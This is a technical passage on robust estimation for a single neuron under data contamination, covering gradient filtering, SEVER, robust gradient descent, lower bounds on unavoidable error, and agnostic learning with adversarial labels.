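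The same argument run backwards gives an error bound. Suppose the clean vectors have variance at most σ² in every direction, and the learner deletes outliers until the remaining vectors have variance of order σ² in every direction. Then δ²/ε is at most of order σ², so the error δ is at most of order

σ√ε.

This bound does not grow with d. Diakonikolas and Kane state it for strong contamination with a sample of order d/ε, up to logarithmic factors. No method can improve the order of the error if we know only a bound on the variance. For sub-Gaussian vectors with covariance I, the error falls to order ε√log(1/ε), which at ε = 0.05 is 0.087 instead of 0.22. That result does not apply directly to gradients, because their covariance depends on the unknown w*.

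The usual way to delete the outliers is a filter with four steps:

1. Compute the average of the remaining vectors and the direction v in which they vary most.
2. If the variance along v is below a fixed multiple of σ², return the average.
3. Otherwise, score each vector by its squared distance from the average along v.
4. Draw a threshold at random between 0 and the largest score, delete every vector that scores above it, and go back to step 1.

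With a random threshold, the filter deletes each vector with probability proportional to its score. When the variance is far above σ², outliers account for most of the total score, so on average the filter deletes at least as many outliers as clean vectors. *Robust Generalized Method of Moments* (2021) lists this as one of the filter's two key properties, the other being that if the filter deletes nothing, the outliers cannot have moved the average much.

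The ten-example dataset illustrates both. At w = 2 the planted gradient's score is 81 times that of each clean one, so the filter always deletes the planted gradient and deletes each clean one with probability 1/81. At w = 0 the planted example raises the variance only to 0.36, and a filter with σ = 1 would keep it. Keeping it does little harm, since the average gradient is then −1.8 instead of −2.

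### From gradient error to weight error

Prasad and colleagues define a robust gradient estimator by how far it can be from the true gradient. At any fixed w, with high probability,

‖estimate − true gradient‖ ≤ A‖w − w*‖ + B₀.

The error has two parts because the clean gradients vary for two reasons. For a linear neuron, a clean example has gradient x(x·(w − w*)) − ξx. The first term varies more when w is far from w*, and the second varies because of the label noise. If the covariates are Gaussian with Σ = I, the largest variance in any direction is ν² + 2r², where r = ‖w − w*‖. A mean estimator with error c√ε times the standard deviation therefore has A = √2·c√ε and B₀ = cν√ε.

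Now suppose that the expected loss is strongly convex and smooth, meaning that its curvature in every direction lies between two positive constants. For a linear neuron these are λmin and λmax. With step size η = 2/(λmin + λmax), a step along the exact gradient multiplies the distance to w* by at most 1 − ηλmin. The estimator's error adds at most η(Ar + B₀), so

new distance ≤ (1 − ηλmin + ηA) · old distance + ηB₀.

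The factor is below 1 exactly when A < λmin, and repeated steps then bring the distance down to

B₀/(λmin − A).

For example, let Σ = I, ν = 1, ε = 0.01 and c = 1, so that A = 0.14 and B₀ = 0.1. From a starting distance of 10, the bound falls to 1.51, 0.31, 0.14, 0.12 and 0.117 in five steps, close to its limit of 0.116. If the labels have no noise, B₀ is zero and the weights converge to w*, even if the adversary edits covariates.

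Prasad and colleagues derive this recursion correctly, but their theorem omits a factor of η that appears in the last line of the proof. The theorem gives the remaining error as B₀ divided by one minus the contraction factor, which can be too small. For example, if Σ = 0.01·I and the estimator adds a constant vector of length B₀ to the true gradient, gradient descent stops at distance 100B₀, while the theorem's bound is only B₀. When λmin + λmax is above 2, the stated bound still holds but is looser than the one proved.

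### Linear regression with heavier tails

The filter requires σ, which changes with w. Prasad and colleagues instead use a mean estimator that Lai, Rao and Vempala published in 2016. It first discards vectors far from a rough centre, then uses the principal components of the remaining vectors to split the space in two. In the half with less variance, outliers can shift the ordinary average only slightly, so the estimator uses that average there. It repeats the procedure on the other half until one dimension is left, which takes about seven rounds for d = 100. The repeated splitting increases the error by a factor of √log d.

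Their regression theorem, which they circulated in 2018 and published in 2020, assumes Huber contamination. The covariates need bounded eighth moments, meaning that the average of (v·x)⁸ is at most a constant times the fourth power of the average of (v·x)², for every direction v. The noise needs a bounded fourth moment, although the written proof checks the linear case only for Gaussian noise. These conditions admit many distributions with power-law tails, which the sub-Gaussian assumption excludes. With the missing η restored and unlimited data, the final error is of order

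ν√(λmax ε log d)/(λmin − A).

For ν = 1, ε = 0.01, d = 100 and Σ = I, this is about 0.21 with hidden constants set to 1 and A neglected. The printed bound does not scale correctly with the covariates. Shrinking every covariate to a tenth of its size multiplies the weights, and any error in them, by ten, but the printed bound falls by a factor of ten.

The theorem is also sensitive to the condition number κ, because A grows with λmax and must stay below λmin. With unlimited data, ε must be below C₁/(κ² log d) for an unspecified constant C₁. If C₁ = 1 and d = 100, the limit is 22% for κ = 1 and 0.2% for κ = 10.

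Each gradient estimate also needs a large sample, of order d²/ε before logarithmic factors, to keep ordinary sampling error no larger than the error from contamination. With d = 100 and ε = 0.05, that is 200,000 examples, and the logarithmic factors raise it to about ten million. The proof also uses a fresh batch at every step, so that the current w doesn't depend on the data used to estimate the next gradient. Prasad and colleagues regard the fresh batches as a convenience and think a more complex proof could probably avoid them. The current proof does not cover strong contamination, because an adversary who sees all the batches can tailor its changes in the first batch to the clean examples in the second. According to Das and colleagues, 2020 papers by Cherapanamjeri and co-authors and by Prasad and co-authors achieve robust linear regression under strong contamination with a sample of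 order d, up to logarithmic factors.

When Σ = I, the average of yx over clean data is w*, so the learner could estimate that average robustly without iterating. This is the same as taking one robust gradient step from w = 0 with step size 1. Its error grows with ‖w*‖, because the largest variance of yx is ν² + 2‖w*‖². Later gradient steps remove this dependence, since the variance of the gradients shrinks as w approaches w*.

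### Holding the algorithm at its start

Prasad and colleagues also give a condition under which their method fails. They take Gaussian covariates with Σ = I, noise level 1 and unlimited data, and let r₀ be the distance from the starting point to w*. Their lemma states that if

ε > C₁r₀/√(1 + 2r₀²),

then for every gradient estimator there is a contamination that holds the algorithm at its starting point. (C₁ is again an unspecified constant, not necessarily the earlier one.) The true gradient at the start has length r₀, and no estimator can guarantee an error below order ε√(1 + 2r₀²). If that error is larger than r₀, then zero is among the possible estimates, and a zero gradient leaves w where it is.

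The threshold is 0.10C₁ at r₀ = 0.1 and 0.58C₁ at r₀ = 1, and it levels off at 0.71C₁ for distant starts. An algorithm stuck at distance 0.1 has only a small error. Above 0.71C₁, however, the lemma shows that the adversary can hold the algorithm at any distance, so the error is unbounded.

The proof has a gap. The lower bound it cites shows that some adversary can cause an error of at least a certain size, but not that the adversary can choose the resulting estimate. The proof assumes without argument that the adversary can force the estimate to zero. As worded, the lemma is false for an estimator that ignores the data and always returns the same nonzero vector, since this moves w at every step. The lemma is still plausible for sensible estimators. In the simulations of Prasad and colleagues, robust gradient descent converged more slowly as ε grew and, once ε was large enough, stayed at its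 starting point.

### SEVER: filtering after the fit

Diakonikolas and colleagues run the filter less often. Their algorithm SEVER fits the model to all the data with any ordinary method, computes each example's gradient at the fitted weights, and applies one round of the filter to these gradients. It then refits on the remaining examples and repeats until the filter deletes nothing. They had tried filtering at every gradient step, but found that the filter rarely deleted anything after the first few rounds, while each round took more computation than a gradient step.

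Filtering at the fitted weights works because the gradients there average to zero. If the clean gradients have an average of length G, the corrupted ones must cancel it, so they average about G/ε in the opposite direction and add about G²/ε to the variance. Either the filter detects this added variance or G is at most of order σ√ε.

In the ten-example dataset, least squares on all the data gives w ≈ 0.0018. At this w, the planted example again has the smallest residual, but its gradient is 18, while each clean gradient is about −2. The example is therefore an outlier by gradient even though its loss is the lowest of the ten.

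SEVER's main theorem covers strong contamination. It assumes that the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, at every w the learner might consider, and that their average is within σ√ε of the true gradient. With probability at least 9/10, SEVER then returns a point where the gradient of the expected clean loss has length at most of order σ√ε, plus any inaccuracy of the fitting method. If the curvature is at least λmin, the estimation error is at most of order σ√ε/λmin. The theorem also allows non-convex losses, but a point with a small gradient may then be far from w*. Later methods for curved activations therefore begin from a robust starting point.

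Requiring one σ for every w weakens the error bound for a linear neuron. With Σ = I, ν = 1 and a search region that reaches a distance of 10 from w*, σ must be at least √201 ≈ 14. At ε = 0.01, the error bound is then 1.4 instead of the 0.1 that the noise alone would give. A separate theorem for least squares gives an error of order √ε when ν = 1, but it needs on the order of d⁵/ε² examples, or four trillion for d = 100 and ε = 0.05. The main text's summary of this theorem bounds the covariates' second moments only from above. This is not enough, because if the covariates are always zero in some direction, the weight in that direction cannot be determined from the data.

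The printed pseudocode also has a mistake. It stops filtering when the sum of the scores is below a multiple of σ, but the theorem requires comparing their average with a multiple of σ². With 5,000 clean examples and σ = 1, the scores could add up to about 5,000, so the printed rule would keep deleting clean data until few examples were left.

### The experiments of 2018

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested a simplified SEVER that deletes a fixed share of the highest-scoring examples in a fixed number of rounds. Their regression experiments used ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. One dataset was synthetic, with 5,000 training examples in 500 dimensions, and the other came from drug discovery, with 3,084 training examples in 410 dimensions. They planted examples designed to cancel the correlation between covariates and labels, which pushed the fitted weights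 towards zero.

SEVER did substantially better than all the other methods against attacks tuned to defeat them, once the planted fraction passed about 1.5% on the synthetic data and 5.5% on the drug data. With 10% planted examples in the drug data, its mean squared test error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other methods and 1.23 without planted examples. Most of the other methods, including deleting the examples with the largest loss, did worse than deleting nothing because they mainly removed good data.

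The SEVER experiments also included a linear spam classifier trained on 4,137 emails from the Enron corpus. With 1% planted emails, SEVER's worst error over all attacks was 7.34%, against 13.43% to 20.48% for the other methods. The error on clean data was 3%. With 3% planted, SEVER's worst error rose to 13.53%. Some planted emails had zero gradient at first because the classifier labelled them correctly, and they became detectable only after SEVER had removed others. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4% on the six attacks that had caused trouble.

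These results support the idea of scoring gradients, but they don't test the theorem. The experimenters left out the random thresholds and stopping rule that the theorem requires, and they tuned the penalty on uncorrupted data. The spam classifier also used a different loss from the squared loss used for a single neuron.

### Compared with trimming

The table compares both methods with the trimmed maximum likelihood of Awasthi and colleagues, in the version that filters the covariates first. The errors are for a linear neuron with Σ = I and ν = 1, and hidden constants are set to 1.

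| | Trimming after a filter | Robust gradient descent | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | strong | Huber | strong |
| Clean covariates | sub-Gaussian, Σ known | bounded eighth moments | bounded fourth moments |
| Error, up to constants | ε log(1/ε) | √(ε log d) | √ε |
| At ε = 0.01, d = 100 | 0.046 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Work per round | one refit | all principal components, then one gradient step | one refit and one principal component |

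Trimming has the smallest error in the table, but it needs thin tails and a known Σ. The two gradient methods can work with less information about the covariates, but their guarantees give only a √ε rate. Robust gradient descent did better than that rate in simulations by Prasad and colleagues. The covariates were d-dimensional Gaussian, and 10% of the examples were outliers with very long covariates and zero labels. The error stayed near 0.1 as d grew, and it rose in proportion to ε. TORRENT, the 2015 trimming algorithm, got worse with dimension, as the ten-example dataset would suggest.

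Robust gradient descent also outperformed TORRENT in an experiment where only labels were corrupted, the setting for which TORRENT has a guarantee. Prasad and colleagues reconstructed photographs of faces partly covered by random blocks. The covariates came from a fixed set of clean face patterns, and the covered pixels acted as false labels. The average error was 0.09 for robust gradient descent, 0.175 for TORRENT and 0.05 for the best possible reconstruction.

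Trimming with gradient steps takes the least computation per step. Robust gradient descent has to compute all the principal components at each step, which takes about as much computation as a full refit. SEVER has to compute only the leading component, which takes a modest number of passes over the data.

All these methods need tuning. Trimming needs an upper bound on ε, the estimator of Prasad and colleagues needs ε and a failure probability, and SEVER needs σ in theory and a deletion rate in practice. Ordinary cross-validation is not a safe way to choose these values, because the validation data contain outliers too. Prasad and colleagues instead compare candidate solutions in pairs by how well their predicted probabilities match the validation data, and keep the candidate that loses the fewest comparisons. In their simulations, this worked about as well as knowing ε. For mean estimation,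 *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions* (2021) gives an algorithm that does not need the outlier fraction in advance.

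## The smallest error that any method can guarantee

With ε = 0.01 and ν = 1, the error bounds given so far for a linear neuron with Σ = I range from about 0.05 to 0.2. Part of this error is unavoidable, because an adversary can edit the data so that two different weight vectors explain it equally well. No algorithm can then tell which one is true, no matter how long it runs or how much data it has.

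Huber's 1964 paper proposed an estimator for the centre of a distribution and proved that no other does better against the worst contamination. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) proved a lower bound that applies to any statistical model, and *Robust Regression via Mutivariate Regression Depth* (Gao, 2017) used it for regression.

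### One dataset, two weight vectors

Let P₁ and P₂ be the distributions of clean examples under the weight vectors w₁ and w₂, and let TV be their total variation distance, the probability that has to move to turn one into the other. If TV is at most ε/(1−ε), a Huber adversary can choose contaminations Q₁ and Q₂ such that

(1 − ε)P₁ + εQ₁ = (1 − ε)P₂ + εQ₂.

To build them, take the larger of the two densities at every point and multiply it by 1 − ε. This function has total mass (1 − ε)(1 + TV), which is at most 1, and it is nowhere below (1 − ε)P₁ or (1 − ε)P₂. The adversary adds the difference between this function and whichever of the two comes from the true neuron, which means adding examples that the other neuron would have produced more often.

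The learner receives data from the same distribution in both cases. The distances from any vector it returns to w₁ and w₂ add up to at least ‖w₁ − w₂‖. So for at least one of w₁ and w₂, the error is at least ‖w₁ − w₂‖/2 with probability at least one half. This argument holds for any sample size N, so more data cannot lower the bound.

Chen and colleagues call the largest distance between two such indistinguishable parameters the modulus of continuity, a quantity they trace to David Donoho and Richard Liu. They prove that no method can guarantee an error of smaller order than the larger of the modulus and the best possible error on clean data. The modulus need not be proportional to ε. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) notes that the dependence on ε can change with how one measures error.

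### A linear neuron with Gaussian data

Suppose the covariates are Gaussian with mean zero and Σ = I, the noise is Gaussian, and Δ = w₁ − w₂. At a given x, the two neurons produce Gaussian labels whose means differ by |Δ·x|. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, bound the total variation between two such Gaussians by |Δ·x|/(√(2π)ν). The average of |Δ·x| is ‖Δ‖√(2/π), so for the full examples

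TV ≤ ‖Δ‖/(πν).

Two weight vectors at distance πνε/(1−ε) are therefore indistinguishable, and for one of them every method has an error of at least

πνε/(2(1−ε)).

With ν = 1, this is 0.016 at ε = 0.01 and 0.083 at ε = 0.05. In this Gaussian case, the distance is exactly (2/π)·arctan(‖Δ‖/(2ν)), which raises the unavoidable error to ν·tan(πε/(2(1−ε))). The two error formulas nearly agree for small ε, but the second grows without limit as ε approaches one half, where contamination can completely imitate a second neuron.

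The bound is zero when there is no label noise. Two noiseless neurons with different weights almost never give the same label to a Gaussian covariate, so the adversary cannot make data from one look like data from the other. This is consistent with some of the earlier theorems, which guarantee exact recovery when ν = 0.

The planted examples in this construction look ordinary. For small ε, their residuals average about 1.25ν in size, compared with 0.80ν for clean examples, and their mean squared component along Δ is about 2 instead of 1. Trimming by loss would first discard many clean examples that have larger residuals.

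A strong adversary can do more damage by also deleting examples. Starting from P₁ or P₂, it only has to reach the midpoint between them, so it can hide a total variation distance of 2ε. The unavoidable error rises to ν·tan(πε), or 0.158 at ε = 0.05. The two neurons share one distribution of covariates, so the adversary can reach the midpoint by changing labels alone, provided it can pick which ones to change. The bound therefore applies to label corruption too. (Both statements assume a large sample, where the random number of changes that this strategy needs stays close to εN.)

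Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the best possible error falls below order νε if the adversary cannot pick which labels it may corrupt, and each label is instead open to corruption with probability ε regardless of its covariate.

### How close a method can come

Gao showed that an estimator based on Peter Rousseeuw and Mia Hubert's regression depth attains the order νε under Huber contamination. The depth of a candidate w is the smallest share of examples, over all directions u, in which u·x and the residual y − w·x have the same sign. The estimator returns the w with the greatest depth.

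A short calculation shows why this works when data are unlimited. At w*, the clean residuals are pure noise, so their signs match those of u·x half the time in every direction. Contamination can reduce the share to (1−ε)/2 but no further. At a vector whose error has length r, the share among clean examples is only 1/2 − arctan(r/ν)/π in the direction of the error, and the planted examples can add at most ε. For the deepest vector to be at least as deep as w*, r can be at most

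ν·tan(πε/(1−ε)).

For small ε this is twice the lower bound. The table gives both for ν = 1 and Σ = I, along with the lower bound for an adversary who chooses which examples to change.

| ε | Unavoidable, Huber | Regression depth, Huber | Unavoidable, strong or label corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.158 |
| 0.20 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 4.38 | 1.38 |

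Gao proves an error of order ν(√(d/N) + ε) from finite data when the covariates are Gaussian with Σ = I, and no method can improve on that order. Contamination dominates this error only when ε exceeds about √(d/N), or about √(dN) corrupted examples. With d = 100 and N = 10,000, that is 1,000 examples, up to constants. An adversary who corrupts fewer examples can still raise the error, but only by a constant factor.

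Nobody knows how to maximise regression depth efficiently in high dimensions. Trimmed maximum likelihood runs in polynomial time, but its error is of order νε log(1/ε), which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of log(1/ε), or about 4.6 at ε = 0.01, ignoring constants. Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart (2018), in *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression*, obtained the same order of error under strong contamination with a different efficient algorithm, for Gaussian covariates with Σ = I and a sample of order d/ε² up to logarithmic factors.

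### Small eigenvalues raise the floor

For Gaussian covariates with a general Σ, the average of |Δ·x| becomes √(2/π)·‖Σ^(1/2)Δ‖. The adversary gains most by separating w₁ and w₂ along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, because the covariates there are small and the labels barely reveal the difference. The unavoidable error under Huber contamination is then at least

πνε/(2(1−ε)√λmin).

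At ε = 0.05 and ν = 1, it rises from 0.083 to 0.83 when λmin falls from 1 to 0.01.

Gao's rates have the same form, and neither depends on the largest eigenvalue of Σ. For the plain distance ‖w − w*‖, the rate is νε/√λmin (Gao writes √λmin as κ, which here is not the condition number). For the prediction error ‖Σ^(1/2)(w − w*)‖, the rate is νε for every Σ.

We can therefore measure how much of an algorithm's dependence on Σ is avoidable. The bound for robust gradient descent with heavy-tailed covariates contains √λmax/λmin, which equals √κ/√λmin, where κ is the condition number of Σ. Of these two factors, only 1/√λmin is unavoidable. The factor √κ makes the bound ten times larger at κ = 100, on top of the difference between √ε and ε. The learner also does not need to know Σ to reach error of order νε, because regression depth does not use it. This does not settle whether an efficient algorithm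 can do without that knowledge.

### Curved activations

The two-point argument carries over to any activation with largest slope L. The mean labels at x now differ by |σ(w₁·x) − σ(w₂·x)|, which is at most L|Δ·x|. The total variation distance shrinks accordingly, and with Σ = I the unavoidable error becomes at least

πνε/(2(1−ε)L).

For a sigmoid, L = 1/4, so the bound is four times that of the linear neuron, or 0.33 at ε = 0.05 and ν = 1. This bound and the other calculations for curved activations below follow directly from the general theorem, but they are not published results for those activations.

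For a sigmoid the bound can be far too low, because large weights push most inputs onto the flat parts of the curve. Two neurons with weight vectors Ru and 2Ru, where u is a unit vector, have noticeably different outputs only when u·x is within a few multiples of 1/R of zero, and their total variation distance is at most 0.11/(νR). With ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, weight vectors of lengths 21 and 42 are indistinguishable, which forces an error of 10.5, while the bound with L gives 0.033. For any fixed ε above zero, the forced error grows without limit as R grows, so a finite guarantee for sigmoid neurons needs a limit on ‖w*‖.

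For the ReLU, the average difference between two neurons' outputs is half that of a linear neuron for every pair of weight vectors. The ReLU returns zero on half of all Gaussian inputs, but x and −x are equally likely, and the output differences at x and −x always add up to |Δ·x|. Halving the average difference doubles the lower bound, to 0.165 at ε = 0.05 and ν = 1. For a leaky ReLU with slope 0.1 on negative inputs, the average difference is 0.55 of the linear one, and the bound is 0.150.

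The same symmetry shows that order νε is attainable for ReLU neurons if computing time is no object. Suppose the learner has unlimited data, and knows ν and that the covariates are Gaussian with Σ = I. It can then return any w whose clean distribution lies within total variation ε of the observed one. The true w* qualifies, so the distributions of w and w* are within 2ε of each other. At x or at −x, the two neurons' outputs differ by at least |Δ·x|/2, which makes the total variation distance at least (1/π)·arctan(‖w − w*‖/(4ν)). The error is therefore at most

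4ν·tan(2πε)

for ε below one quarter, or 0.25 at ε = 0.01 and ν = 1. The leaky ReLU satisfies the same bound. A sigmoid neuron also allows an error proportional to ε when ε is small and ‖w*‖ has a known limit, with a constant that depends on that limit.

The known guarantees for thresholded gradient descent are weaker. Rathnashyam and Gittens prove error bounds that grow as √(ε log(1/ε)) for sigmoid, leaky ReLU and ReLU neurons. Without its other factors, the bound is 0.21 at ε = 0.01 and 0.030 at ε = 0.0001, so reducing corruption a hundredfold lowers it only sevenfold. They prove no matching lower bound, and they suggest a version of Gao's result for these three activations as a useful next step. For ReLU and leaky ReLU neurons with Gaussian covariates, the calculation above indicates that the square root comes from the algorithm or its analysis, since the data contain enough information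 for an error linear in ε.

### Heavy tails

Heavy-tailed noise alone does not change the order of the error. Gao extends his upper bound to noise with any symmetric density that stays above a fixed positive constant near zero, provided the covariates are Gaussian and independent of the noise. This includes Cauchy noise, which has infinite variance, so ν denotes its scale instead. The bound still holds because regression depth uses only the signs of the residuals, so very large residuals have no more influence than small ones.

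Heavy-tailed covariates can matter much more. *Robust Linear Regression* (Bakshi and Prasad, 2020) shows that a bound on the covariance is not enough for any method, even when the labels have no noise. For example, let one coordinate of x be 0 with probability 0.99 and ±10 with probability 0.01, so that its variance is 1. An adversary who replaces the 1% of examples where it is nonzero removes all information about the corresponding weight. The same attack works for any ε if the coordinate is ±1/√ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise.

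Bakshi and Prasad therefore assume that the covariates are hypercontractive. For some even k of at least 4 and a constant C, the average of (v·x)^(2r) must be at most the r-th power of C times the average of (v·x)², for every direction v and every r up to k/2, with x centred at its mean. They also allow noise that depends on the covariates, and define w* as the weight vector with the smallest expected squared loss. Under these assumptions no method can guarantee a prediction error below order

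νε^(1−2/k).

At k = 4 this is ν√ε, and as k grows the exponent approaches 1.

An example with a single weight and ε = 0.01 shows where the square root comes from. Let the covariate be ±1 with probability 0.99 and ±3.16 with probability 0.01, and let the noise be ±ν in the common examples and ±3.16ν in the rare ones. Call the best weight w₁ when all signs are independent. If the noise in the rare examples instead always has the same sign as the covariate, the best weight rises by 0.01 · 3.16 · 3.16ν, divided by the covariate's mean square of 1.09, which is 0.092ν. The two distributions differ by 0.005 in total variation, which is less than ε, so the adversary can make them identical. The learner then cannot tell whether the rare examples are clean and should count towards the answer, or were planted. With 3.16 replaced by ε^(−1/4), the same construction gives a shift of order ν√ε for every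 small ε.

This example depends on noise that is linked to the covariates. For independent noise, Bakshi and Prasad state a smaller lower bound, of order νε^(1−1/k), and say that it holds even when the noise is uniform on an interval. This cannot be correct as worded in their introduction. If the noise is uniform on [−ν, ν], w₂ cannot produce a label further than ν from w₂·x, so the total variation distance between the two neurons is at least the average of min(1, |Δ·x|/(2ν)). Hypercontractivity ensures that a fixed share of the covariates has a sizeable component along Δ, so two neurons within order ε of each other in total variation can differ by at most order νε in prediction error. A lower bound of order νε^(1−1/k) does apply if the noise is bounded by a multiple of ν but its sign may depend on the covariate. In the example above, noise of size ν in the rare data points still moves the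 best weight by 0.029ν.

If the neuron is linear and the noise is Gaussian and independent of the covariates, regression depth achieves a prediction error of order νε with unlimited data. This holds even when the covariates have only bounded fourth moments, provided ties in the sign count are split evenly. The √ε in the guarantee for robust gradient descent is therefore unavoidable only if the guarantee must also cover noise that depends on the covariates.

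## Adversaries who change only the labels, 2020 to 2025

The guarantees so far assume that clean labels come from a neuron plus noise, and most measure success by the distance to that neuron's weights. Work on agnostic learning assumes only that examples come from one fixed distribution and that the covariates satisfy some condition. The labels may depend on the covariates in any way, so there may be no true weight vector to recover. The learner instead looks for a neuron whose expected squared loss is close to OPT, the smallest loss that any neuron attains (usually among weight vectors up to a given length).

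This framework covers label corruption, because data from a neuron with some labels rewritten follows one of the allowed distributions. It generally does not cover edited covariates, because the edits can violate its condition on the covariates. Its goal also differs from recovery under strong contamination, because both OPT and the learner's loss include the adversary's examples.

OPT also replaces ε as the measure of corruption, so the size of the false labels matters as well as their number. Suppose w* = 2 and there are ten examples with x = 1, nine with the correct label 2 and one with the false label −998. For a ReLU neuron, OPT is 99,604, and the best-fitting neuron outputs 0 instead of 2. Achieving a loss within a constant factor of OPT therefore does not help find w*.

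### Gradient descent on the squared loss

Frei, Cao and Gu (2020), in *Agnostic Learning of a Single Neuron with Gradient Descent*, analysed ordinary gradient descent started at zero. They assume bounded labels, covariates of length at most R and a strictly increasing activation, and they compare the learner with weight vectors of length at most 1. At some step, the loss is at most

(12(L/γ)³ + 2) · OPT,

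plus a sampling error of order 1/√N. Here γ is the smallest slope for inputs between −2R and 2R.

The proof tracks the distance from the current weight vector w to the best one, v. Part of each gradient step comes from the difference between the outputs of w and v, and moves w towards v. The slope bound makes this part at least proportional to the squared difference in outputs. The rest of the step comes from labels that disagree with v, and can push w away by at most a multiple of v's loss. While the outputs are far apart compared with that loss, the distance to v falls by at least a fixed amount at every step. The distance starts at no more than 1, so this can last only a limited number of steps. The argument works for any labels on the training examples, so it also covers an adversary who inspects the whole sample, although Frei and colleagues state the theorem for independent examples.

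The factor in front of OPT can be very large. For a sigmoid with R = 1, γ is 0.105 and the factor is 164. When labels lie between 0 and 1, always predicting 0.5 gives a loss of at most 0.25, so the guarantee is informative only if OPT is below about 0.0015. The bound does not explicitly depend on the dimension d, but R usually grows with d, as Frei and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. If Σ = I and d = 100, R is at least 10, and the sigmoid's factor is at least 2 · 10²⁵. A leaky ReLU with slope 0.1 on negative inputs has a factor of 12,002 for every R.

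For the ReLU, whose slope can be zero, the bound weakens to order √OPT, so an OPT of 0.0001 allows a loss of order 0.01. Even this weaker bound requires the covariates to be spread out, meaning that their projection onto any plane has a density above a fixed positive constant near the origin. Some condition of this kind is necessary, because Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir had found a distribution on which gradient descent from a random start fails to learn a ReLU neuron even from noiseless labels. Frei and colleagues did not know whether the square root came from their analysis or from the non-convex loss.

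*Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise via Gradient Descent* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2022) removed the square root for isotropic log-concave covariates, which have mean zero, Σ = I and a density whose logarithm is concave, as standard Gaussian covariates do. For both ReLU and sigmoid neurons, gradient descent on the squared loss, regularised where needed, reaches C · OPT + τ, where C is a universal constant. The proof shows that essentially all points where the gradient vanishes are nearly optimal, so gradient descent does not get stuck at a poor solution.

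For the sigmoid, this was the first constant-factor guarantee in polynomial time, even with Gaussian covariates. The factor in the theorem of Frei and colleagues is not constant, since it grows exponentially with R. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the sigmoid result needs d/τ examples, or 10,000 when d = 100 and τ = 0.01. For the ReLU, the required sample size grows only as a power of log(1/τ) as τ shrinks.

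### Sharpness in place of strong convexity

Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2023), in *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness*, changed the update instead. They drop the slope factor σ′(w·x) from the gradient and use the average of (σ(w·x) − y)x. This is the gradient of another loss, the average of

∫₀^(w·x) (σ(r) − y) dr,

which is convex for every non-decreasing activation. Such a stand-in is called a surrogate loss.

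Suppose a ReLU neuron has one weight, and every example has x = 1 and y = 2. At w = −1, the gradient of the squared loss is zero, so gradient descent stays there. The surrogate gradient is −2, which moves w up towards 2.

The surrogate in this example is a straight line for negative w, so it lacks the curvature that strong convexity requires. Wang and colleagues rely on a weaker property, called sharpness or a local error bound. If w* now denotes the best-fitting weight vector, sharpness means that for some μ > 0 and every w in a region around w*,

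gradient · (w − w*) ≥ μ‖w − w*‖².

Strong convexity constrains the gradients at every pair of points, while sharpness constrains them only for pairs that include w*. In the example, sharpness holds with μ = 1/3 for all w between −4 and 4.

Arbitrary labels can destroy sharpness close to w*, but not further away. This is easiest to see for a ReLU neuron with Gaussian covariates and Σ = I. Let Δ = w − w*. Since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, averaging over x and −x gives

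E[(σ(w·x) − σ(w*·x)) Δ·x] = ½‖Δ‖².

If every label equalled σ(w*·x), the left side would be the inner product of the gradient and Δ. Other labels can change that product by at most √OPT · ‖Δ‖, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A small enough gradient step therefore still moves towards w* whenever ‖Δ‖ exceeds 2√OPT, and the surrogate's minimum lies within 2√OPT of w*. A similar pairing of x with −x bounds the loss at that minimum by (1 + √2)² · OPT, or about 5.8 · OPT.

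Wang and colleagues prove sharpness under much weaker conditions on the covariates:

- The examples with w*·x ≥ m‖w*‖, for some fixed m > 0, must contribute at least a fixed amount a to the second moment in every direction. For Gaussian covariates with Σ = I and m = 0.5, a is 0.31.
- The probability that v·x exceeds r in size must fall faster than r⁻⁴ in every direction v.

Discrete and heavy-tailed covariates can satisfy both conditions. The activation must be zero at zero, and its slope must be above a positive constant for all positive inputs. This requirement allows the ReLU and the leaky ReLU but excludes the sigmoid.

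The factor is larger under these weaker conditions. For the Gaussian ReLU neuron, the formula in their theorem gives about 2,000 with hidden constants set to 1, compared with 5.8 from the direct calculation. Each step of the algorithm shrinks the squared distance to w* by a constant factor and adds an error of order OPT, so the number of steps grows only logarithmically in 1/τ. If the tails fall as r⁻⁶, the algorithm needs a sample of order d/τ, up to logarithmic factors. If they fall exponentially, the sample size grows only as a power of log(1/τ).

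### From a small loss to accurate weights

Suppose now that the clean labels do come from a sigmoid neuron with weight vector w* and noise level ν. All labels lie between 0 and 1, and an adversary rewrites a fraction ε of them. Each rewritten label has a squared error of at most 1, so the loss at w* is at most ν² + ε, and OPT is no larger. A learner with a constant-factor guarantee returns a vector ŵ with loss at most C(ν² + ε), apart from τ. Since ŵ and w* both fit the same labels, their outputs must be close to each other:

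E[(σ(ŵ·x) − σ(w*·x))²] ≤ 2(C + 1)(ν² + ε).

If the slope is at least γ for all inputs that occur, it follows that

‖ŵ − w*‖ ≤ √(2(C + 1)(ν² + ε)/λmin)/γ.

The estimation error bound is thus of order (ν + √ε)/(γ√λmin). It vanishes on clean data only if ν = 0, and without noise it falls only as √ε.

Both weaknesses come from the factor C. Suppose x = 1 in every example and w* = 0, so each clean label is 0.5, and the adversary changes 1% of the labels to 1. The best-fitting weight moves only to 0.02, but OPT is 0.0025, so a guarantee with C = 2 permits any weight up to 0.22. The same guarantee permits a weight of 0.41 without an adversary if the clean labels are 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability.

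Frei and colleagues show that gradient descent avoids the factor and reaches OPT + τ when the label noise averages to zero at every x. This also holds for the ReLU if the covariates are spread out. In logistic regression with corrupted labels, trimmed maximum likelihood has an error nearly proportional to ε, though it minimises a different loss.

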